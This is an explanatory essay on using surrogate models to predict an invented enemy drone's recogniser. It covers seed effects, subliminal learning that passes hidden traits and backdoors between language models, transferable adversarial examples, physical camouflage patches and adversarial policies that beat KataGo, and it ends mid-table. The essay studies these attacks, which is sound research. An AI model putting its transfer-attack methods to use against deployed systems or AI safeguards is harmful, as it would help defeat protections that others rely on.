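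Data affected how often a model failed much more than which requests it failed on. Chang and colleagues attribute about 49 per cent of the variation in overall failure rates to the text, although the uncertainty is large (12 to 70 per cent). The right photographs might therefore give the army a surrogate that finds about as many trucks as the original, which is good enough for an exercise, but not one that predicts which trucks the original will miss.

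Seeds also change the answers to ordinary questions. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared fifty training runs of small language models, ten at each of five sizes. Models of the same size usually had similar accuracy, but their individual answers agreed only moderately, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. At that level, two models answering questions with four equally popular options would give the same answer about 62 per cent of the time.

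Some details of the training data affect a system's behavior in ways that someone watching the system would have no particular reason to suspect. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, trained a small robot arm to put a ball in a basket by imitating recordings of a human operator. With one of the four kinds of model in the study, the arm hardly ever started to move. The operator had typically waited almost three seconds before beginning each demonstration, and the model had learned to wait too. When Cowling cut the pauses and retrained the model, the arm moved.

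### Objective, architecture and later tuning

Even someone who knew a system's objective exactly might not foresee how it would achieve it. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) used one general reward for many simulated robot tasks. It rewarded the robot for finishing and for bringing the object closer to its goal, without prescribing a method. A robot that had to put a drawer into a cabinet learned to flip the drawer over repeatedly and then push it in, without ever gripping it firmly.

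Makers can choose an objective that makes separate training runs behave more alike. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, 2026) does this with the formula an analyst could use for the drone's choice between a tank and a truck. In that formula, $k$ measures how reliably a system picks the action it values more. Suppose one run values turning left at 1 and turning right at 0, and another run has the values reversed. With $k = 10$, the first almost always turns left and the second almost always turns right. With $k = 0.5$, the first turns left 62 per cent of the time and the second turns left 38 per cent of the time, so they behave much more alike. The method lowers $k$ wherever separate runs seem likely to disagree and raises it as training settles. Across 18 simulated control tasks, this cut the differences between runs by up to a factor of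 a hundred while the systems still performed well.

This would help the army only if the enemy trained its drone this way and the army copied the method. Even then it might not help much, because Hussing and colleagues measure agreement only in situations that the trained systems reach. Two drones could fly almost identically in every situation they normally meet and still react differently to a decoy that neither has encountered.

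Architecture has a measurable effect, but differences due to the random seed can hide it. D'Amour and colleagues gave a test of social stereotypes to five BERT models that differed only in their seeds. The range of their scores was larger than the range among the top six models on the test's public leaderboard, which differed in size, architecture and training data. Five models are enough to show that seed effects can be large, but not that architecture is unimportant.

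The effect of later tuning depends on what the makers change. Cowling fine-tuned one pretrained robot model in two ways on the same demonstrations. Adjusting about 0.07 per cent of the weights produced 4 successes in 110 attempts, while a method that made about 17 per cent of them trainable produced 130 in 200. This is one task on one robot arm, and any ordinary test would reveal a difference that large. The effects of small changes in tuning can be harder to notice. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, changing the order of the safety examples made almost no difference. But when D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing the fine-tuning seed considerably changed the stress-test results, while accuracy on the ordinary test stayed within about a point.

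### Hidden traits and shared starting points

A surrogate trained on the original's answers may also pick up its hidden quirks. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found one way this can happen, which they named subliminal learning. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes the experiment. Cloud's team gave a "teacher" model a preference for a particular animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the animal and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student developed the same preference. This worked when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when they came from independently trained ones.

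A simplified version of Cloud and colleagues' explanation takes one step of training. Let the base model have weights $\theta_0$, and let $\delta$ be the change that turned it into the teacher. For some input, let $g$ be the list of how much the output would rise if each weight rose slightly. The teacher's output then differs from the base model's by about $g \cdot \delta$. A student that starts at $\theta_0$ and learns to imitate the teacher changes its weights by a small multiple of

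$$(g \cdot \delta)\, g$$

The dot product of this step with $\delta$ shows whether the step goes in the teacher's direction. It equals $(g \cdot \delta)^2$, which is never negative, so small imitation steps move the student towards the teacher or leave it no further away, whatever the input is about. If the student starts from different weights, its own $g$ is different, so the product is no longer a square and the step may move the student towards the teacher or away from it.

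Most later experiments support the finding that a shared base model matters. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tried to pass on a fondness for cats, dogs or tigers between two model families, OLMo and Qwen, and found no transfer in either direction. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested an ability instead of a preference, training a student on a teacher's answers to ordinary questions after the teacher had learned to count letters. In the most successful version, a student from the same base model as the teacher improved its letter-counting accuracy by 32.5 points to 59.8 per cent. A student from a different base model, Nemotron, scored 9.5 per cent, about the same as without the training. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), researchers have also passed on backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers.

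Tang and colleagues found that transfer between different base models is possible, but usually much weaker than between models that share a base. They trained thousands of small Pythia models on numbers generated by teacher models, then counted the students that showed a stronger preference for the teacher's favored animal than every student in a comparison group.

| What the two base models shared | Students above the whole comparison group | Median gain among those students |
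|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The gain is the increase in the probability that the student names the animal when asked for its favourite. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often took so much training that the students got worse at ordinary language. In the OLMo family, sharing starting weights was no better for transfer than sharing the training text. When students were trained on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, traits passed between different models, with no consistent advantage for pairs from the same base. Those probabilities covered the animals' names, which never appeared in the text. An outsider who sees only a model's written answers is more like the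 students trained only on numbers.

A copy made from a different base model can answer ordinary questions as the original does but lack its hidden traits. If testers find no backdoor in such a copy, they have learned little about whether the original has one. The copy will also have quirks from its own base, which testers may wrongly attribute to the original.

The army should therefore try to find out which base model the enemy started from. If the V2U's makers did retrain YOLOv5, a surrogate built from the same public weights is more likely to share the V2U's oddities than one built from another recogniser. This is partly a guess, because the subliminal-learning experiments used language models. The student models in those experiments also learned from thousands of their teachers' answers, whereas the army has only forty films.

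### Do large models grow alike?

Some evidence also suggests that surrogates may be more trustworthy than this. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that increasingly capable models converge on a shared way of representing the world, even if they have different training data and architectures. A representation is the list of numbers a network computes internally for an input. Two networks have similar representations if, for example, both place pickups close to trucks and far from ambulances.

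Researchers disagree about how strong this convergence is. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) challenged it after correcting for ways large models can look alike by chance. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), larger models still agreed more about which inputs are close neighbours after this correction, but the trend towards overall similarity largely disappeared. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction itself may have removed the trend, and consider the question open. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that untrained networks scored higher than trained ones on one common measure of similarity, so some of the apparent agreement comes from architecture.

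A surrogate needs more than similar representations, because two systems can have those and still act differently. Two drones' recognisers could both place pickups next to trucks, but the drones could have different thresholds for diving, so that only one dives at pickups.

Evidence about errors is more directly useful. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from hundreds of language models. On one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, against 33 per cent by chance. Errors were more alike among models from the same company. They were also more alike among more accurate models, even those from different companies and with different architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models'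 mistakes become more similar as capability rises, so today's models may be more alike than those in either study. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time.

This helps a surrogate only to a limited extent. Even if a surrogate got wrong every question that the original got wrong, it would give a different wrong answer to 40 per cent of them, at the average rate on Kim and colleagues' leaderboard. A real surrogate would also answer some of those questions correctly, so it would predict even fewer of the original's mistakes. Closely related models agree much more often. One pair from Meta, in which one model was apparently built on a close relative of the other, gave the same wrong answer to 97 per cent of the questions that both got wrong.

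Models may also agree less on unfamiliar inputs, where testers most need them to agree. Kim and colleagues used exam-style questions, a familiar kind of input for language models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that models that differed only in their seeds agreed well about common words but poorly about rare ones, where they were further apart at the end of training than at the start. The larger models in the study slowly became more alike late in training, but the smallest never did. The versions of BiT also disagreed on a quarter of ObjectNet, even though they were large for their time and shared a starting point.

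Convergence is therefore more useful to someone studying a frontier language model than to the army. A drone's recogniser has to fit on a small computer, its makers may have trained it on military photographs that outsiders don't have, and the army cares about rare scenes.

Convergence can even make surrogates misleading. If the ten recognisers in the army's sensitivity analysis all learned from similar public photographs, they may share a mistake about the ambulance that the original doesn't make. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, the forecasting errors of three companies' models had an average correlation of about 0.77. If $n$ models have errors of equal size and every pair has correlation $\rho$, averaging them reduces random error only as much as averaging this many independent models would:

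$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

For ten models with $\rho = 0.77$, the answer is about 1.3.

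## Do weaknesses found on a surrogate exist in the original?

The army's camouflage designers want a paint pattern that makes the enemy's recogniser miss a truck, but they can test patterns only on their surrogate, so they need to know how often a pattern that fools one recogniser also fools another. Researchers have studied this question for more than a decade, mostly with digital photographs instead of painted trucks.

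An adversarial example is a picture altered slightly so that a model mislabels it. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack requires one particular wrong label. The designers need only an untargeted attack, because a drone that mistakes a truck for a tractor, a shed or a tree will pass it over. When an alteration developed on a surrogate also fools the original, researchers say that it transfers.

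### Why one alteration can fool two models

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, explain transfer in terms of slopes. A model's loss on a picture is high when its answer is bad. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss would rise if each pixel got slightly brighter. Let $g$ be the original's gradient and $\hat g$ the surrogate's. A small change of size $\varepsilon$, in the direction that harms the surrogate most, raises the original's loss by about

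$$\varepsilon\,\frac{\hat g \cdot g}{|\hat g|} = \varepsilon\,|g|\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. Someone who had the original's weights could make $\theta$ zero and raise the loss by $\varepsilon\,|g|$. So $\cos\theta$ is the fraction of the effect that remains when an attacker has to work from a surrogate.

Suppose a picture has only two pixels and the original's gradient is $(3, 4)$. If the surrogate's gradient is $(4, 3)$, the cosine between the two gradients is 0.96, so the attack keeps almost all of its effect on the original. If the surrogate's gradient is $(4, -3)$, the cosine is zero and the attack has no effect on the original.

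Two models can differ a great deal and still share many weaknesses, because images have so many dimensions. A typical photograph in these experiments consists of about 150,000 numbers, so a random direction is almost at right angles to the original's gradient, with a typical cosine of about $1/\sqrt{150{,}000}$, or 0.0026. If a surrogate's gradient had a cosine of only 0.1 with the original's, changing the photograph along it would be nearly forty times as effective as adding random noise of the same size.

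The formula also shows that an original with a large gradient is easy to fool whatever the surrogate. Demontis and colleagues add a third influence: how much the surrogate's loss would change after retraining on a fresh sample of similar data. If the loss would change a lot, an alteration that looks very damaging may exploit a quirk of that one surrogate. Smoother, simpler models have fewer such quirks and usually made better surrogates in experiments on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces.

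Gradients probably align because models trained for the same job rely on some of the same features. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) mapped which parts of an ostrich photograph mattered to two versions of the same image recogniser. The ordinary version relied on feather texture and patches of background, while a version trained to resist adversarial examples relied more on the head, body and legs. An alteration that disguises a leg should affect any model that relies on legs, but an alteration to a patch of background may affect only one model. The maps illustrate this explanation but don't prove it.

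Random differences between models make transfer less likely. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, argue that where training pictures are sparse, a model's random starting weights largely determine how it labels a picture. This is another case of underspecification, and adversarial examples tend to lie in these sparse regions.

### What a transfer rate leaves out

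Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, use a strict definition of success. Both models must label the unaltered picture correctly, and both must mislabel the altered one. If $S$ is the surrogate, $O$ the original, $x$ a picture with correct label $y$, and $x'$ its altered version, the transfer rate is the share of pictures for which

$$S(x) = O(x) = y, \qquad S(x') \neq y, \qquad O(x') \neq y$$

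Under this definition, a mistake that the original would have made anyway doesn't count as a success for the attack. Other measures can mislead readers who don't know how often the original is wrong on unaltered pictures. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) reports one set of tests in which recognisers mislabelled 28.3 per cent of the photographs before they were altered and 30.0 per cent afterwards. The alterations raised the error rate by only 1.7 percentage points, but the second figure alone would suggest a serious weakness.

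A transfer rate also depends on what counts as a success. When Katzir and Elovici tested recognisers of small colour photographs, 36 per cent of alterations transferred in the untargeted sense and 23 per cent in the targeted sense. For handwritten digits, the figures were 8 and 2 per cent.

These averages combine pictures with very different transfer rates. A few of the altered digits fooled most of the originals, but most of the altered digits fooled hardly any. A 36 per cent transfer rate therefore doesn't mean that every truck has a 36 per cent chance of escaping detection. The pattern might nearly always hide one kind of truck seen from the side and never hide another.

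In *SoK* (2023), Suya, Suri and colleagues surveyed 164 attacks on image recognisers whose inner workings the attacker cannot see. They complain that researchers typically report a success rate, and sometimes the number of queries, but not how success varies between pictures and tasks. They also found that some attacks succeeded more often when run for longer, so a low success rate may mean only that the researchers stopped early.

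### What the attacker doesn't know

Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, measured how much less effective an attack is when the attacker knows less about the original (*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*). They trained a simple image recogniser that labelled 73 per cent of small colour photographs correctly, then attacked it five times with different amounts of information about it.

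| What the attacker knew about the original | Accuracy left after the attack |
|---|---|
| Its weights | 8% |
| Its training data and architecture | 10% |
| Its architecture only | 15% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

An attacker who knew nothing about the model did only ten points worse than one who had its weights. When the researchers blurred the surrogate's training pictures to imitate a different camera, the attack did another two points worse. They warn that other models may behave differently, and this one was small and not very accurate.

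These averages are encouraging for the army, but they don't show which pictures will transfer. To study this, Katzir and Elovici trained 102 recognisers with the same architecture, data and training method but different random starting weights. Two served as surrogates and the other hundred as originals. They made 10,000 altered pictures on each surrogate, in matching pairs, and checked whether both members of a pair gave the same result on the originals.

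The surrogate and the original agreed about 80 per cent of the time, but mostly because the alterations fooled neither of them. When the researchers left out alterations that had fooled none of the originals, agreement fell to 27 per cent for untargeted attacks and 14 per cent for targeted ones. An army that knew everything about the enemy's training except the random seed could still have trained its surrogate twice and got different answers about the same pattern.

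Katzir and Elovici draw too strong a conclusion from their experiment when they say that predicting whether a given alteration will transfer is "practically impossible" without the original's weights. Their method produced alterations that only just fooled the surrogate, so a small difference between the models could make them fail on the original. Demontis and colleagues note that alterations that a surrogate mislabels with high confidence transfer better. An alteration that easily fooled ten different surrogates would be much more likely to fool the original than one that barely fooled a single surrogate, though it still might fail.

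Katzir and Elovici also used random forests, which classify pictures using many decision trees, as the originals. They took the alterations made on a neural network for handwritten digits and tried them on a hundred of these forests. The average transfer rate was 74 per cent, compared with 8 per cent when the originals were neural networks. The two sets of results had a correlation of only 0.24, so the pictures that fooled one type of model were a poor guide to those that fooled the other.

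### The closest copy isn't always the best surrogate

Miller and Vosoughi (2020), in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, showed that the most dangerous surrogate need not have the original's architecture and training procedure, although many researchers had assumed it would. They trained recognisers for about ninety passes through the data, saved a copy at each stage, and compared fully trained surrogates with copies from part-way through training.

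In one test, the original was a ResNet18, a common image recogniser, which labelled about 95 per cent of unaltered photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 15.6 per cent on photographs altered using a fully trained ResNet18 surrogate, and to 2.2 per cent on those altered using a partly trained one. Someone who tested only with the fully trained surrogate would have underestimated how vulnerable the original was.

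The same surrogate also worked better against other architectures when it was partly trained. For example, its adversarial examples cut GoogLeNet's accuracy to 5.6 per cent instead of 26.6 per cent. The advantage was usually smaller on ImageNet, and one of the five kinds of surrogate showed almost none there. The advantage disappeared when Miller and Vosoughi trained both models to resist adversarial examples.

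The partly trained model recognises objects less accurately and probably agrees with the original less often on ordinary pictures. But its loss is smoother, and its gradients resemble those of other models at least as much, so it reveals more of the original's weaknesses. The army may therefore need one surrogate that matches the drone's ordinary behaviour as closely as possible, for training air-defence crews, and another that exposes more weaknesses, even if it mislabels more trucks.

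### Surrogates of defended systems

The enemy's engineers may have trained their recogniser to resist adversarial examples, usually by including altered pictures in its training data. Fenaux and colleagues tested whether a surrogate needs the same protection, using nine attacks and 181 recognisers, some defended and some ordinary. Awad and colleagues studied a similar question by training ordinary and robust versions of 36 architectures. For the transfer tests, they chose eight surrogates and sixteen originals, and altered 2,000 photographs.

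The table shows average results on ImageNet. Transfer is greater when the number in the middle column is larger or the number in the last column is smaller. The middle column uses Fenaux and colleagues' defended surrogate with median robustness.

| Surrogate and original | Errors added (Fenaux and colleagues) | Accuracy left (Awad and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary surrogate, ordinary original | 33.2 points | 32.9% |
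| Defended surrogate, ordinary original | 8.2 points | 26.6% |
| Ordinary surrogate, defended original | 1.7 points | 48.1% |
| Defended surrogate, defended original | 4.2 points | 13.2% |

Both studies found that a defended surrogate works better than an ordinary one against a defended original, but they disagree about ordinary originals. Fenaux and colleagues' attacks on these worked about four times as well from an ordinary surrogate as from a defended one, while Awad and colleagues found that defended surrogates worked better.

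The strength of the defences probably explains much of this. Awad and colleagues trained their robust models against changes of at most 2 steps per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Fenaux and colleagues took defended models from a public benchmark that tests them against changes of 4 steps on ImageNet and 8 on a collection of smaller photographs, so many of those models probably had stronger training. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that a little robust training makes a model a better surrogate for ordinary originals, but a lot makes it worse. More robust training makes the surrogate smoother, which helps transfer, but it also turns the surrogate's gradients away from those of ordinary models, which eventually hurts transfer more than the smoothness helps.

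One result doesn't fit this explanation well. Against ordinary originals, Fenaux and colleagues' least robust defended surrogate did worse on average than their most robust one. That surrogate may have been weak for reasons other than mild training. Awad and colleagues also allowed larger changes to the images, up to 16 steps per pixel, while Fenaux and colleagues allowed 4 on ImageNet. Larger changes can damage the visible features that robust models rely on. Running both designs with the same models and the same limits would settle the question, but nobody has done this.

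In both studies, alterations transferred better from defended surrogates to ordinary originals than in the opposite direction. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports the same asymmetry. Fidelity, the share of pictures on which two recognisers agree, is the same whichever of them is the surrogate, so fidelity alone cannot predict transfer if transfer depends on the direction.

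The same paper tested defences that clean up a picture before it reaches the recogniser. Alterations developed against simple filters also worked against other simple filters, but they worked poorly against stronger cleaning methods. A drone's camera software may have a similar effect when it removes noise and compresses the picture. If the army leaves that software out of its surrogate, the army's designers may choose patterns that the real camera's software would erase.

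The army doesn't know whether the enemy defended the recogniser, but it may not need to. Fenaux and colleagues calculated how much an attacker would gain from being told whether a model was defended, compared with having to guess. The attacker gained something in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and photograph collection, but never more than about one percentage point. They see this as evidence that openness can harm security. For the army, the result is mostly good news, because designers who try both defended and undefended surrogates would lose little by not knowing.

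### Attacks on commercial services

In laboratory tests, the original is usually a public model trained on public data. Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, tried transfer attacks on image-recognition services sold by Google, Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba, whose models and training data they couldn't see. They used 180 combinations of surrogate and attack, and made 36,000 altered pictures for each of two tasks. The table gives the results for recognising objects. Its first two columns of figures are averages over combinations that used one family of surrogates.

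| Service | Correct label missing | Surrogate's wrong label present | Correct label missing, with random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% | 39.1% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% | 36.7% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 3.8% | 16.5% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 9.7% | 25.4% |

Deciding what counted as a success was difficult because the services return several labels at once, from lists that differ from the surrogate's. Amazon's service labelled a picture of a baseball "sports" with 92 per cent confidence and "baseball" with 79 per cent. Mao and colleagues had to decide which labels were equivalent and how much confidence a label needed to count. The second figure for Alibaba is higher than the first because a service can return both the correct label and the wrong one. The researchers warn against using these results to rank the services, which may also have changed since.

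The last column shows a surprising result. Adding strong random noise to the pictures, with almost no information from the surrogate, did more damage than the average transfer attack. The comparison isn't quite fair, since many of the attacks changed the pictures less, but it suggests that some of the apparent transfer is just the effect of degrading the pictures. The army's designers should therefore compare each pattern with a control, such as random blotches in the same colours. If the blotches hide a truck equally well, the pattern doesn't exploit anything specific that the surrogate and the original share.

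Several laboratory findings did not hold in Mao and colleagues' tests. Simpler surrogates weren't reliably better, and in some tests a medium-sized one beat both smaller and larger versions. This doesn't directly contradict Demontis and colleagues, who measured complexity by how much a model's loss varied, whereas Mao and colleagues counted layers and weights. No architecture was best overall. Surrogates pretrained on a large public dataset were more accurate, but they were worse for untargeted attacks on object recognition and better for targeted ones. Mao and colleagues concluded that finding a good surrogate takes trial and error.

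Trial and error requires some feedback from the original, and the army gets almost none. Suya and colleagues call attacking without any feedback the most challenging case. They also found that claims about which attack is best often did not hold once every attack had the same information. The army should be wary of success rates from studies in which the attacker could query the original thousands of times.

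### A Jeep seen from the air

Even with the original's weights, the designers would still have to get their pattern from a computer onto a truck. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues tested this step with a Jeep, driving it around a remote property while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They designed patterned patches to hide the Jeep from three recognisers, using full knowledge of each. When they added the patches to the pictures digitally, the recognisers found almost nothing.

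Printed patches worked much less well. They confused the recognisers at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern clearly. The researchers estimate that hiding something from a distant surveillance aircraft might take patches at least as large as football fields. The invented drone starts looking for a truck from three kilometres away, and its camera could not pick up a fine pattern at that distance.

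The study also estimates that, in video, a patch that worked on 99 per cent of frames would still let the recogniser find the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, often enough for software to track it. That calculation assumes the failures are evenly spaced. But successive frames look very similar, so a patch that works on one will probably work on the next. The failures may therefore come in clusters with much longer gaps between them, and a drone that had to choose within a few seconds might see no frames where the patch failed.

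The result was different for radar. When the researchers simulated small metal reflectors on vehicles in radar images, the recogniser's score fell from 57 to 32 per cent. Retraining it on images with reflectors raised its score to 56 per cent, so an enemy who noticed the reflectors could undo almost all of their effect.

Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues conclude that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US Department of Defense than academic research implies, and point out that cheaper and more practical ways of hiding often exist. Their conclusion is reasonable for surveillance from a distance, but applies less well to a small drone flying close to a road. The study also left out decoys, which are meant to attract attention and may be easier to make because the owner can choose their size and position. The findings are discouraging for an army trying to hide its own trucks,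 because a pattern that transfers perfectly between recognisers may still fail when painted on a truck.

### Leads and missed weaknesses

A weakness found on a surrogate is a lead that someone should check on the original. Finding none is much weaker evidence about the original, which may have weaknesses that the surrogate lacks. Suppose the designers try 1,000 patterns on their surrogate, and someone with the enemy's recogniser could tell them what each pattern would really do.

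| | Fools the original | Doesn't fool the original |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the surrogate | 20 | 30 |
| Doesn't fool the surrogate | 38 | 912 |

In this invented example, the surrogate is useful because patterns that fool it have a 40 per cent chance of fooling the original, compared with 4 per cent for patterns that don't fool it. But the designers would throw away 38 of the 58 patterns that fool the original, because those 38 don't fool the surrogate.

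Missing some weaknesses is acceptable to the designers, who need only one good pattern, but not to a tester who wants to show that the original is safe, because a single missed weakness could be the one that matters. Laboratory researchers have also missed weaknesses in this way. According to Fenaux and colleagues, earlier studies had tested defended recognisers using only ordinary surrogates. On the collection of smaller photographs, the best attack using an ordinary surrogate added 4.6 points of error. The best attack using a defended surrogate added 17.2 points, almost four times as much, so the defences were weaker than the earlier tests had suggested.

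The value of a lead also depends on the consequences of being wrong. Katzir and Elovici give the example of someone trying to get past an airport's face-recognition system, for whom even an 80 per cent chance of success would be unacceptable. A convoy commander might feel the same about driving painted trucks past the drones. But if the trucks have to make the journey anyway, painting them with a pattern that has a 40 per cent chance of working could be worthwhile, as long as the drivers don't take extra risks because of it.

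An outside evaluator of a frontier AI model can often check a possible weakness found on a surrogate by testing for it in the original. Attacks on language model safeguards have transferred unevenly, so each one is worth checking.

The army can use decoy trucks to test whether a pattern that fools the surrogate also fools the real drones. Suppose the drones normally dive on nine out of ten unpainted decoys. If the pattern made no difference, the chance of them passing over three painted ones would be $0.1^3$, or one in a thousand. This assumes that the three decisions are independent, which they won't be if all three decoys stand in the same shadow, so the army should spread them out and park an unpainted decoy near each one. But every test gives the enemy a chance to notice which trucks survive, photograph the pattern and retrain the recogniser before the army has painted its real trucks.

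## What goes wrong when a system is tuned against the wrong opponent?

An army can also use a surrogate to train a machine that learns. Suppose engineers want a robotic supply truck that can dodge the invented drone. They run the truck's driving software through thousands of simulated journeys while the surrogate attacks, and reward the software whenever the truck arrives intact. The software will learn whatever works against the surrogate, including tricks that work only because of the surrogate's quirks.

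Let $J(\pi, o)$ be the share of journeys a truck survives when it drives in way $\pi$ against opponent $o$. Training searches for the $\pi$ that maximizes $J(\pi, S)$, where $S$ is the surrogate. The army needs a high $J(\pi, O)$, where $O$ is the original, but training never uses that number. If the surrogate always turns left after a missed dive, the truck will learn to swerve right. The real drone may turn either way, and the truck probably won't have learned any other response.

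### Partners from other training runs

In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) measured this kind of overfitting in simple computer games. They trained two agents (programs that learn to act) together in one game and repeated the training with different random seeds. They then paired player 1 from one run with player 2 from another. They named the effect joint-policy correlation, where a policy is the rule an agent uses to pick its actions.

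The results go into a square table. In this invented example, three training runs each produced a pair of players, and each number is a pair's average score.

| | Player 2 from run 1 | Player 2 from run 2 | Player 2 from run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 from run 1 | 30 | 18 | 21 |
| Player 1 from run 2 | 20 | 31 | 19 |
| Player 1 from run 3 | 22 | 20 | 29 |

The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, holds the pairs that learned together. They average $\bar D = 30$. All the other pairs are strangers, and they average $\bar O = 20$. The proportional loss is

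$$\frac{\bar D - \bar O}{\bar D} = \frac{30 - 20}{30} = \frac{1}{3}$$

If every number in the table were about the same, the players would have learned skills that work with anyone.

The losses in the real experiments depended heavily on the game. In laser tag, agents see only part of the map and score by hitting each other with a beam. In the other two games, they collect apples or find their way to a destination.

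| Game | Trained together | Strangers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, smallest map | 30.4 | 20.0 | 34% |
| Laser tag, middle map | 23.1 | 9.1 | 61% |
| Laser tag, largest map | 20.2 | 5.7 | 72% |
| Collecting apples | 147.3 | 146.9 | 0.3% |
| Finding a destination | 108.7 | 106.3 | 2% |

(For the middle map, the paper prints a loss of 62.5 per cent, which doesn't quite match its own averages.)

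Each score adds up both players' points, so the laser-tag losses don't show which player did worse. Agents that learned together may have been better at finding each other. Still, the agents paired from separate runs had the same code, map and objective and differed only in the seed, while a surrogate usually differs from the original in far more ways.

The last two rows are reassuring for training on tasks that hardly depend on what the other agent does, such as collecting apples or driving a truck through mud. Dodging a drone, however, depends almost entirely on the drone's behaviour.

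### Beating a superhuman Go program

A much stronger player might have fewer gaps than the fairly simple laser-tag agents, and the board game Go is a good place to check. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, capture stones by surrounding them, and try to control more of the board. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to download, learned by playing against itself and is far better than any human professional.

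In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker solely to beat KataGo, which they kept fixed while the attacker learned by playing against it. The attacker had no access to KataGo's weights, but it could query KataGo's network about any position to help it plan.

The first attacker won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, so KataGo chose moves without exploring how the game might continue. It won by luring KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. When the researchers added a rule against early passing, this attacker lost every game.

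A second attacker, trained against the patched KataGo, gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds and captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

This attacker won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without search. Search lowered the attacker's win rate, but it still won most games. Go programmers count search in visits, roughly the number of positions a program examines before it moves. At 4,096 visits, where KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans, the attacker won 95.7 per cent of games against the patched version and 97.3 per cent against the ordinary one. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker won 72 per cent of 50 games.

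The attacker beats KataGo, which beats Go professionals, but ordinary amateurs beat the attacker. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of later work on these attacks, KataGo's developer explains that rings are rare when KataGo plays itself, so it has too few examples to learn from. For a surrogate builder, this means a system can beat every opponent it normally meets by a wide margin and still lose to a weak one that does something odd.

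### What carried over to other programs

The attacker, trained only on KataGo, won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1 per cent) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5 per cent), two other superhuman programs. The best human players almost never beat these programs, so the wins show that the weakness is shared. But someone who had used KataGo as a surrogate for Leela Zero would have seen the attack win 97 per cent of games on the surrogate and only 6 per cent on the real target.

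One of the researchers, a Go expert, did much better after learning the trick from the attacker's games. The expert won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program that the team didn't run, and also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each. Other players have since used the trick against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. The attacker plans its moves by simulating KataGo's replies, so its plans often fail against a program that replies differently. The expert understood why the trick works and could adjust. An army that finds a weakness in its surrogate should therefore try to work out why it can be exploited, as well as recording the exact moves.

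The attackers overfitted too. For much of its training, the first attacker won over 90 per cent of games against both the latest KataGo and a version from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's history. As it kept training against the latest version, its win rate against the older one fell to about 22 per cent, even though the older version is weaker.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, after Wang and colleagues had published their first results, KataGo's developers began playing 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions containing rings. By May 2023 the second attacker won none of 50 games against a new network using 32 visits. The researchers then trained the attacker further against the improved networks, and it won 47 per cent of 400 games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

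Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own, which by then included more ring positions. The second alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The third replaced KataGo's usual network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, the design behind large language models. They then trained new attackers against each defence. The 27 per cent figure in the table comes from *Beyond the Board*.

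| Defence | Defender's visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 82% |
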